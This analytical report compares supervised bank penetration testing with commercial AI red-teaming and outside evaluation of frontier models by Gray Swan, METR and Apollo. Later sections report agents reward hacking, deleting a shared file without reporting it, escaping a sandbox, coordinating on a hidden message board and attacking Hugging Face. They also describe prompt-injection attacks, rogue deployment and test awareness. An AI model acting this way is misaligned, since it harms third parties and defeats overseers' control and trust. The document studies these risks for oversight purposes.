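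The bank still has an advantage because it knows its own systems far better than the regulator does. Under both CBEST and DORA, the regulator checks which functions are in the test, but the bank identifies the systems that support each one. If the bank omits a neglected server that handles some payments, the regulator may not notice.

STAR-FS is closer to an ordinary penetration test. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024) lets the firm manage the test, define the scope with its suppliers and add caveats to any report it disagrees with before the regulator sees the results. Testers who suspect manipulation report it to CREST, whereas CBEST testers report it to the regulator.

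STAR-FS standardises severity ratings, something British testers had resisted. In the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification*, a finding has "critical" impact if it gave the testers full control of the target and let them do everything the scope asked them to try. A separate scale rates how easily an attacker could do the damage. Testers still have to use judgment, but these definitions leave less room for disagreements like the one Lin and colleagues found over a default password.

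### Qualifications and in-house testers

CBEST and STAR-FS both require testing firms to employ people with CREST's certificates for managing and carrying out simulated attacks. According to Pen Test Partners, which sells STAR-FS tests, the two people leading a test must each have 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience, including 4,000 hours at financial institutions. At 1,750 hours a year, 14,000 hours is eight years of full-time testing.

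DORA's requirements are lower. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each, and together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The testing firm must also provide five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet these requirements if it takes steps to manage the extra risk and records those steps.

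Some firms may use their own staff instead. The authority must approve this and check that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The in-house team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for its group's IT company, for the previous 12 months. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm.

A firm that uses in-house testers must hire outside testers for every third test. The European Commission counts a mixed team as in-house, so adding one consultant to an in-house team does not meet this requirement. The largest banks, which EU law classes as "significant", may use only outside testers.

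DORA requires a threat-led test at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval for a particular firm. An insurer that tests every three years and uses outside testers for every third test would go nine years between outside tests. Its own staff may know the systems better than outsiders and find more, but they depend on the insurer for their salaries, a stronger tie than a consultant's fee.

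### What supervision changes and what it leaves

Supervision should raise *c*, the chance that a serious flaw is in scope, because the bank can no longer set the scope alone. If the reader is the regulator, supervision should also raise *r*, the chance that a finding reaches the reader. Councils in the PSN also had to show officials their reports, but the threat of disconnection gave them a reason to test less. Banks face a milder version of this problem. CBEST has no pass mark, and the Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same bank during the test. A bank may still prefer its supervisor not to see a long list of faults, but it can't avoid this simply by dropping the service that worries it from the test.

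The bank still pays, so testers still have a reason to please it. To counter this, CBEST requires them to report the bank if they suspect that it has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff, altered a report or pressed for a good result. This gives honest testers some protection, since they can tell the bank that reporting is mandatory. But testers who report a client may lose that client's other work, and perhaps other banks' too. The regulators' latest summary of results does not mention any such reports, which may mean that banks behave well or that testers keep quiet.

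In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), the regulators strongly encourage banks to change testers between assessments and promise more scrutiny of those that don't. They want a wider variety of methods, which makes sense given how much testers differ in what they find. Rotation should also weaken testers' financial incentive to go easy on a bank, because they have less to gain from it if they don't expect to get the next CBEST contract.

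But rotation requires enough qualified firms, and strict experience rules limit their number. The Commission's rules allow for exceptional cases in which a bank cannot find suppliers who meet all the criteria. Scarcity may have one benefit, since a tester with plenty of other work can risk annoying a client. A bank with a short list of accredited firms also might not have a lenient one to choose, as polluting plants in Gujarat did when they chose their auditors.

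Supervised testing changes very little for a bank's customers, who see only anonymous summaries covering many firms. *r* is therefore close to zero for anyone who wants to know about one particular bank. This secrecy is easier to defend than in a bug bounty, because the regulator knows about the flaws and can press for repairs.

After a test under DORA, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, mainly so that authorities in other countries will accept it. The attestation must give the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and whether the testers were in-house, but it need not include any findings. A bank whose testers took over its payment system can therefore get the same attestation as one that kept them out.

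### What the published results show

The 2025 summary covers 13 CBEST assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not patched their systems, and staff at some firms kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Help desks failed to check who was calling. Poor separation between parts of a network helped testers reach sensitive systems, and badly tuned alarms failed to detect the testers' activity.

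The foreword to the 2024 guide had already included the same lesson about basic precautions, drawn from earlier rounds. The summaries don't list the firms that took part or show whether any had taken part before, so the repeated lesson doesn't show that CBEST fails to improve banks. A bank could have fixed everything after its own test while the next bank tested made the same mistakes.

The figure of 469 is also hard to interpret. The Bank of England does not report how many tactics the testers tried, how many tests achieved their main objective or how often the testers needed a leg-up. One flaw can make several tactics possible. For instance, a stolen administrator's password might let a tester read files, move to another machine and switch off an alarm.

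Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether supervised tests find more weaknesses than ordinary ones. Finding weaknesses in banks is not in itself impressive, because most banks have them. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank's latest supervisory review, a general review rather than a set of red-team tests, found deficiencies at 92% of lenders.

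Counting findings would be a poor way to compare ordinary penetration tests with threat-led ones. The Commission notes that an ordinary test often examines a single system in detail, while a threat-led test follows an attack through the whole organisation. The ordinary test might therefore list more flaws but miss the chain of small ones that leads to the payment system.

Supervised tests are also much bigger. Three people working full-time for DORA's minimum of 12 weeks would do 180 days of work, while the typical penetration test described by Happe and Cito's interviewees takes 20 at most. If a supervised test found more, the extra time alone might explain the difference.

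Regulators could get a better, though still rough, measure of what ordinary testing misses from tests that banks already run. DORA requires yearly tests of every system that supports a critical function, so most weaknesses that a threat-led team exploits will be in systems that someone else tested within the past year or so. The authority could check how many of those weaknesses the earlier reports mentioned. It would have to exclude flaws that appeared after the earlier test.

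### Cost and the number of tests

Neither the CBEST guide nor the Commission's rules state how much a test costs, but a bank has to pay two specialist suppliers and keep senior staff involved for most of a year. Attacking live systems can also crash them or damage data. The Commission therefore wants to restrict these tests to firms important enough to justify the burden and risk.

Regulators' time is another limit. The Commission requires the authority to provide a manager and at least one alternate for each test and to take part in every phase. To avoid overburdening officials, it requires formal approval only for decisions that directly affect the test. At 13 assessments a year, the British regulators could cover 39 firms once every three years. STAR-FS can reach many more firms, but only because the regulator does less and the firm regains much of its control over the scope and the reports.

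Even a well-supervised test soon goes out of date. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and recommends combining them with automated checks and continuous monitoring. DORA's yearly tests partly fill the gaps between threat-led ones. But no regulator has to approve the scope of the yearly tests, and a bank can use its own staff for them if they are independent and free of conflicts of interest.

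## Gray Swan as a commercial AI red-teaming firm

AI developers usually buy red-team tests with no supervisor to help set the scope or read the drafts. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson founded Gray Swan, one of the firms that sell these tests, after years of research at Carnegie Mellon University on how AI systems fail under attack. The firm also sells software that blocks the kinds of attack its tests reveal. It runs public contests, and in December 2026 it began publishing rankings of AI models, including its customers' models.

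### What Gray Swan sells and who pays

Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, describes three Gray Swan products. Shade is software that automatically attacks a client's AI system. Cygnal monitors a running system and blocks dangerous behaviour. Arena is a platform where people compete for prizes by breaking models. Gray Swan also sells private tests by human red teamers. In May 2026 it had more than 20 customers, a mix of AI labs and large companies, and raised $40 million from investors.

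| Line of business | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests by people | Client | Client, who may publish a summary |
| Shade | Client | Client, who may publish a summary |
| Cygnal | Client | Client |
| Arena contests | Sponsors, including AI developers, at least in part | Public, at least in summary |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan | Public |

Private tests are run like ordinary penetration tests. According to Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet*, the firm scopes each test to the client's system, prioritizes the client's concerns and agrees on rules of engagement. It offers start-ups "credible third-party validation" to give their boards and customers confidence. A commissioned tester is therefore selling reassurance as a third party, and the client's concerns shape what it tests.

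Gray Swan's offer is better in two respects than what British penetration-testing clients described. Its report includes transcripts that clients can use to reproduce each failure, whereas most of the testers Knowles and colleagues interviewed did not mention including a proof of concept. Gray Swan also picks its testers from the top performers in its contests, and contest performance is probably a better guide to skill than a certificate.

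AI labs cite the firm's work in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Link counts 11 recent cards that do so, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to *gray swan*, an online note on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the firm tested that model on a benchmark of 19 scenarios for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also used Shade to attack the model in coding and computer-use tasks, with up to 200 attempts to refine an attack.

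Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected mistakes in the benchmark's grading, and the published numbers use the corrected grades. The corrections may well have been right, and disclosing them is better than making them quietly. But when a client helps correct the grading of its own test, readers need the scores from before and after to judge how much the corrections helped the client.

The labs also give Gray Swan an endorsement that is more valuable than a fee. In Link's announcement, a partner at one of the firm's investors praises it for being "named in their system cards" and says that corporate security teams now apply the same standard. If Gray Swan lost a big lab as a customer, it would lose part of the credential it uses to sell to others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should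 not depend on it financially or operationally. With more than 20 customers, Gray Swan may depend little on any single fee, but the number of customers does not show how much it depends on the labs' endorsement.

### The 2025 agent contest

The UK AI Security Institute hosted Gray Swan's largest contest up to then, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions, and tried to make them produce 44 specific harmful behaviours. The organisers released these behaviours in four waves, and contestants shared $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. The Decoder puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000 and reports that every system broke its own rules under attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) illustrates a successful attack in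 which an agent disclosed another patient's medical records.

Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* that sponsorship from two AI developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had brought the prize pool to $170,000. The organisers kept the models anonymous during the contest, so contestants could not easily have held back when attacking a sponsor's model.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly across models and behaviours, each model would have faced about 82,000 attempts, or about 1,860 per behaviour. By comparison, Shade had at most 200 attempts to refine an attack on Mythos Preview. Two people on a ten-day penetration test would each have to make about 4,100 attempts a day to reach 82,000.

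The contest was also cheap, at less than $3 in prizes per success, not counting the cost of running the models and checking the results. Many of the 62,000 successes were probably variations on the same attack, so the number of distinct weaknesses must be much lower. The organisers also chose the 44 behaviours, so although a crowd of 2,000 makes it more likely that someone will find a weakness within that list, it doesn't help find harms outside it.

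### How few contestants succeed

The 2025 totals average roughly 900 attempts and 31 successes per participant, but these averages do not show how many of the successes came from a few experts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more detailed figures, apparently for a contest in November 2026. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 red teamers (26%) broke any model, and they made 157,308 breaks in total, an average of 133 each.

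If a client hired three people at random from such a crowd, there would be a 40% chance that none of them had broken a model. The chance would be 22% for a team of five and 5% for a team of ten. Paid professionals should do better, since some contestants presumably tried for an hour and gave up. But the spread in results resembles the one among penetration testers working on the same network, where a few people made most of the findings.

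Choosing testers by their contest results avoids most of this risk, and Gray Swan can do it because it owns the records. But someone who wins contests by producing listed behaviours on demand may be no better than average at noticing a harm that nobody thought to list.

It is less clear whether people still find more than automated attackers do. Gray Swan says its human testers make unexpected findings that some automated tools miss. This is a sales claim, though the firm also sells the automated tool. The nearest experimental evidence comes from ordinary networks, where Yu and colleagues found that AI assistance greatly improved the typical tester but an unaided person got the highest score. AI developers are also building their own automated attackers. OpenAI has trained a red-teaming model called GPT-Red, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of july 2026* (2026).

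A separate weakness of fixed test suites is that developers can prepare for them, whoever wrote the attacks. Arena adds contestants' submissions to benchmarks, so a later model may face attacks that its developer has had months to study. A high score on such a benchmark is good evidence that the developer has dealt with old attacks, but weaker evidence that the model would resist someone who can read its replies and try new attacks.

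### The public tracker

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result. They keep the test items private so developers cannot train on them.

One benchmark measures how often an agent reward hacks, or cheats on an ordinary task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each of the 20 models works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

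| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck, but neighbouring models are hard to separate. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be nearly as low as GPT-6.2 Sol's or nearly as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. The scores also depend on the definition of cheating. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under that definition, an agent that deletes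 a colleague's file might not be cheating if no rule mentioned the file. Rates from the two organisations therefore should not go in the same ranking.

No model comes first on everything. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on indirect prompt injection, with a 2.3% chance of failing at least once in 15 different attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, each would have had about a 17% chance of working on Nemotron.

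Other figures on the tracker cover only one attempt, which makes the risk look lower. Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some people know attacks that work and others do not, but Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

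### How comparable results change the incentive

Gray Swan sets the same test for every model and publishes the result whether or not the developer approves, so developers can't narrow the tracker's scope, soften its wording or hold back a bad result.

Comparison also makes the numbers easier to interpret. If a developer reported in its own system card that its agent cheated in 8% of runs, few customers would know whether that was good. When a rival scores 0.8% on the same test, they can see that a much lower rate is possible, which gives the developer a commercial reason to reduce cheating. Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes for a "race to the top".

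In such a race, developers will favour whatever the tracker measures. A developer with limited staff might improve its 17 scores and neglect a problem the tracker doesn't cover. The tests also seem to cover mainly models that customers can already use, so a bad result comes too late to delay a release. Because the test items are hidden, outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes like those Gray Swan and Anthropic found in the earlier benchmark. Gray Swan does publish the data for each model and environment, which helps outsiders check the arithmetic and spot odd results.

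### When the ranker has customers

InternetUA reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. Faisal adds that the firm has a written conflict-of-interest policy but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Kolter, the firm's co-founder and chief scientist, as a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers, took the first seven places for reward hacking, with OpenAI's models in the first four.

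None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured anyone. Nvidia is developing 12 new benchmarks with the firm, and its model still came last on prompt injection. Google DeepMind helped to pay for the 2025 prizes, and one of its models came last on cheating. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different measure, using tests by FAR.AI, a non-profit, of the safeguards on four models. An attacker could get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have done more work on safety, and companies that do more of it are also more likely to hire Gray Swan.

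Customers could also gain a subtler advantage without any dishonesty. The attacks in the tracker come partly from Arena contests, which Gray Swan also uses to train Shade. A developer that pays for Shade can therefore practise against attacks similar to those in the public test, even if it never sees a test item. Its score would improve partly because its model was safer and partly because it had practised on similar attacks. Gray Swan could help readers by marking which developers were customers when it tested their models.

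This problem is more serious when the firm's own product is involved. On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Cygnet is a Gray Swan product, so the entry appears to show Nvidia's model with Cygnet added. If that version scores much better than the plain one, the tracker also advertises Gray Swan's product. The comparison would be fair only if Cygnet had not learned from the attacks in the test or similar ones.

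### Selling both the test and the cure

Gray Swan's *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* advertises Shade to find weaknesses before launch and Cygnal to catch any that remain afterwards. A firm that sells both has a reason to find many faults, whereas the usual worry is that commissioned testers have a reason to find few.

This bias helps a reader who sees a clean report, but it burdens the client with more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose half of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw. An ordinary tester catches 60% of the flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the sound systems, so 29% of its clean reports go to flawed systems. A tester hoping to sell protection might catch 80% of the flaws and wrongly flag 20% of the sound systems, so only 20% of its clean reports would go to flawed systems. However, one in five of its alarms would be false, compared with about one in 60 for the ordinary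 tester.

The bias reverses once the client has bought the product, because a serious finding in the next test would suggest that the tester's own protection had failed. If the tester now caught only 40% of flaws and went back to raising few false alarms, 38% of its clean reports would be for flawed systems. A clean first test from such a firm is therefore stronger evidence than a clean retest after the sale.

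Firms that sell protection can fairly reply that they have more resources and better attack data than firms that only test. Gray Swan's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* says that most vendors build defences against known attacks, whereas every new technique from Arena feeds into its customers' defences. Link puts the collection at more than a million attack records. A small consultancy could not easily assemble a similar collection. Contests also need prize money, and Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that this reached $300,000 in the October 2026 relaunch.

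This reply is convincing about the chance of finding an in-scope flaw, but it does not help if the client narrows the scope or keeps the report private. Exclusive data also create a motive for secrecy, because an unpublished attack is worth more to a firm when only its customers are protected against it. Gray Swan advertises that most of the attacks it tests with "haven't been published yet". There are good reasons not to publish a working attack immediately, but a firm that profits from the delay should not be the only one deciding how long it lasts.

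### Acquisitions

Several firms that specialised in testing AI now belong to security vendors with other products to sell. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera, known for a public game in which players tried to trick a model into revealing a password. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to red-team their own AI applications.

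A security vendor that buys a testing firm ends up, like Gray Swan, selling both tests and defenses against the problems they find. Other vendors have developed both themselves. CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* includes exercises in which its red team attacks while a blue team defends with help from Charlotte AI, a CrowdStrike product. Such an exercise can train the client's staff well and also serve as a sales demonstration for Charlotte AI.

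Ownership by an AI developer causes a different problem. Promptfoo's software can still find real flaws for customers to fix in applications built on OpenAI's models. But a clean result for one of those models would no longer be independent, because OpenAI would own both the model and the test.

Even a tester that stays independent may rely on a developer's technology. Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026) reports that Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to AI Defense, its product for securing AI systems. If a customer's agent also runs on Claude, the attacking model and its target may have the same blind spots. Yang and colleagues found shared blind spots even among models from different companies.

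A client can get most of the benefit of a vendor's attack data without the conflict of interest by buying protection from one firm and the retest from another. Each acquisition makes this harder because it leaves fewer firms that sell only tests.

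## Outside testing of AI models before release

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced agents. It has evaluated models from several of the largest developers and takes no money from them, so its work shows which problems of commissioned testing remain even when the developer doesn't pay the tester.

### From GPT-4 to company risk reports

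METR began as ARC Evals, a team within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. In early 2023 the team tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. OpenAI wrote at the time that the testers could not train the model further and did not have the final version. The team took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work.

METR has said its early work was not an audit. An auditor can normally demand the records it needs, whereas METR saw what each company chose to show it. METR still describes its past work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partnerships to "pilot" risk assessments.

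By late 2025 METR was also checking companies' own safety arguments. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. This helps readers of the public version, because a reviewer who has read the redacted passages can object if the cuts are misleading.

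METR (2026) did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. Anthropic produced a revised report about three weeks after the first. METR reviewed both versions, explained how its two reviews differed, and told readers to start with the review of the original. Readers can therefore see what changed, which they could not do with the scores Gray Swan published after Anthropic helped correct the grading.

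METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone testing a model before release does not have that evidence.

### Days to test a model

Outside testers have had anywhere from no access to a model before its release to more than 20 working days. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that the time was shrinking, in some cases from weeks to days (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the AI company caps how much they can use it.

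A usage cap can limit testing as much as a short deadline. If the cap allows 1,000 requests a day and each run of an agent task takes 50, the tester gets 20 runs a day. Reliably catching an attack that works once in a hundred attempts takes about 300 runs, which would take 15 days at that rate.

Tests have also become more expensive to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to make a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

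Testers also have to work with whatever version of the model is ready, and results from an early version may not apply to the one the company releases. In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo quickly found that the model deferred too much to its system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. A fault that obvious can take up the time available in a short test and hide subtler faults.

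Until recently, outside testers often tested a model's final version shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing this late leaves almost no time for repairs. A serious finding also threatens the launch date, so the company has a strong reason to dispute it or call it minor.

### Fees, donations and free credits

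Evaluators differ in what they accept from the companies they test. Gray Swan charges fees. Anthropic described its arrangement with Apollo as a contract, which suggests, but does not prove, that Apollo was paid. The UK AI Security Institute has a government budget.

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK institute, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it use the companies' models for free. AVERI, an auditing organisation, similarly refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google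 DeepMind.

Whether free credits amount to payment depends on what the evaluator does with them. If METR uses Anthropic's credits to test an Anthropic model, the credits resemble the temporary accounts that a British council sets up for its penetration testers. But METR says it also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to buy those. A company that withdrew its free tokens would raise METR's costs but would not stop the donations that pay its staff.

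### Four companies in one risk report

METR's most ambitious assessment so far is its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside one of these companies, meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

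METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR looked at companies' AI agents and at how well the companies monitored them. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring and found several new weaknesses that a test of the model alone would have missed.

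According to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. This is much better than letting a client soften the wording, but a company can still make an unwelcome conclusion easier to dismiss by withholding the best evidence for it.

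METR's conclusions also relied partly on what the companies told it, including incidents they reported privately. In some cases, it treated a lack of evidence as informative too. That is reasonable when a company would have noticed and reported an incident, but not when the company could have missed it.

### Access as a substitute for the fee

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily. "As a result," he said, "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this led to short testing windows and limited connections.

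An evaluator can therefore depend on access much as a contractor depends on fees. A hired tester who goes easy on a client mostly gains repeat business, while METR would gain the chance to examine the developer's next model. Donors fund METR to study the most advanced systems, and it can't do much of that without access from developers.

Depending on developers for access is in one respect worse than depending on them for fees, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. A penetration testing firm with 100 clients can lose one with little effect. If there are five frontier developers, an evaluator that falls out with one loses access to a fifth of the companies whose models it tests.

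METR probably has more to lose from exposure than an ordinary tester, though, since a reputation for honesty is most of what it has to offer donors. It has also published unwelcome findings without losing access. In March 2026 it reported the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and in October it reported others at OpenAI after a three-week test there. Both companies were still working with it that autumn. These cases show that a company will tolerate some criticism, but outsiders can't tell from them how often an evaluator decided not to argue over a redaction or a phrase, because such decisions rarely become public. Outsiders also might not hear about a company that refused access in the first place.

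The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, wrote a conflict-of-interest standard for evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard does not address how companies can use future access to influence evaluators. Requiring evaluators to disclose that they hope to be invited back would tell readers little, because all evaluators hope for this. Companies would lose this influence only if they could not withhold the invitation, as a bank cannot refuse a CBEST test.

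### Criticism of METR's funding and social ties

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators such as METR among its staff, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the arrangement to banking supervision. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm would have to withdraw from an audit if its staff were as close to the client.

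The financial part of the argument is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Under an earlier name, Coefficient funded the centre that METR came out of. METR seems to have mostly cut ties with Coefficient, but Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

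Gyges's other two objections are that METR is much smaller than Anthropic and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The funding METR announced on 14 August partly addresses the complaint about staff numbers. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Assuming for illustration that each employee costs $500,000 a year, that would pay its current staff of 35 for about four years, or twice as many people for two. The money also makes METR less likely to need any one donor, but it doesn't weaken friendships or give METR a legal right to enter a company.

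Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same complaint more broadly in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel about this if the companies were BP and Shell. He also holds METR to its own conflict policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less.

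His second article gives specific cases. The Forum's checklist covers evaluation staff who work for the tested company at the same time, but not those who have just left or are about to join. One evaluator on a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". Another METR researcher who worked on the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies in it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

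The job talks are the most worrying of these. Someone hoping for an offer has a reason to be agreeable, whereas a former employee may know where the weak points are and may even bear a grudge. Bak-Coleman found the case through METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. That candour is to METR's credit, though a reader might reasonably prefer that it had taken the person off the assessment.

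Neither critic shows that METR changed a finding to please anyone. Both rely heavily on connections that are common in a small field, where people who can evaluate frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them. The criticism is strongest against the claim that METR's position is equivalent to a bank supervisor's, which was Gyges's main target. It is a weaker reason to ignore METR's reports, particularly when a finding reflects badly on a company its staff are accused of being too close to.

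### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models on its own computers. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that only OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the research model drove most of this activity.

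Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated it over several days on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had worked together on ways to cheat in the evaluation, and about 700 joined the attack. Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed from OpenAI's first public statement that a few agents had escaped separately (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026), so even a specialist could not judge the scale of the incident without access to the company's records.

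Apollo argues that tests of a final model could not have caught this. It gives three general reasons why such tests fall short:

- Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.
- Many depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.
- Models increasingly recognise that someone is testing them.

Apollo is plainly right about the research model, which OpenAI was not about to release and so did not have to test for release. GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case, because METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of that model on 26 June. Such an evaluation can reveal a tendency to cheat, and METR had already found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. But a test of one model would not have shown what hundreds of agents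 would do with a shared message board and a flaw in the sandbox.

Outsiders would also have needed to be involved early. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, starting in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. METR had published its Frontier Risk Report about a week earlier. If OpenAI's own staff did not understand what they were seeing, a private list of known incidents would have helped little.

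Apollo proposes embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's. It has an interest in this remedy, since it reports in the same article that it has been preparing to become such an evaluator. But METR made the basic point in January 2025, 18 months before the break-in, in an article arguing that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

### Models that recognise a test

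Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently as a result. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could use this ability to appear harmless until release. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly lowered their emissions when their software detected an emissions test.

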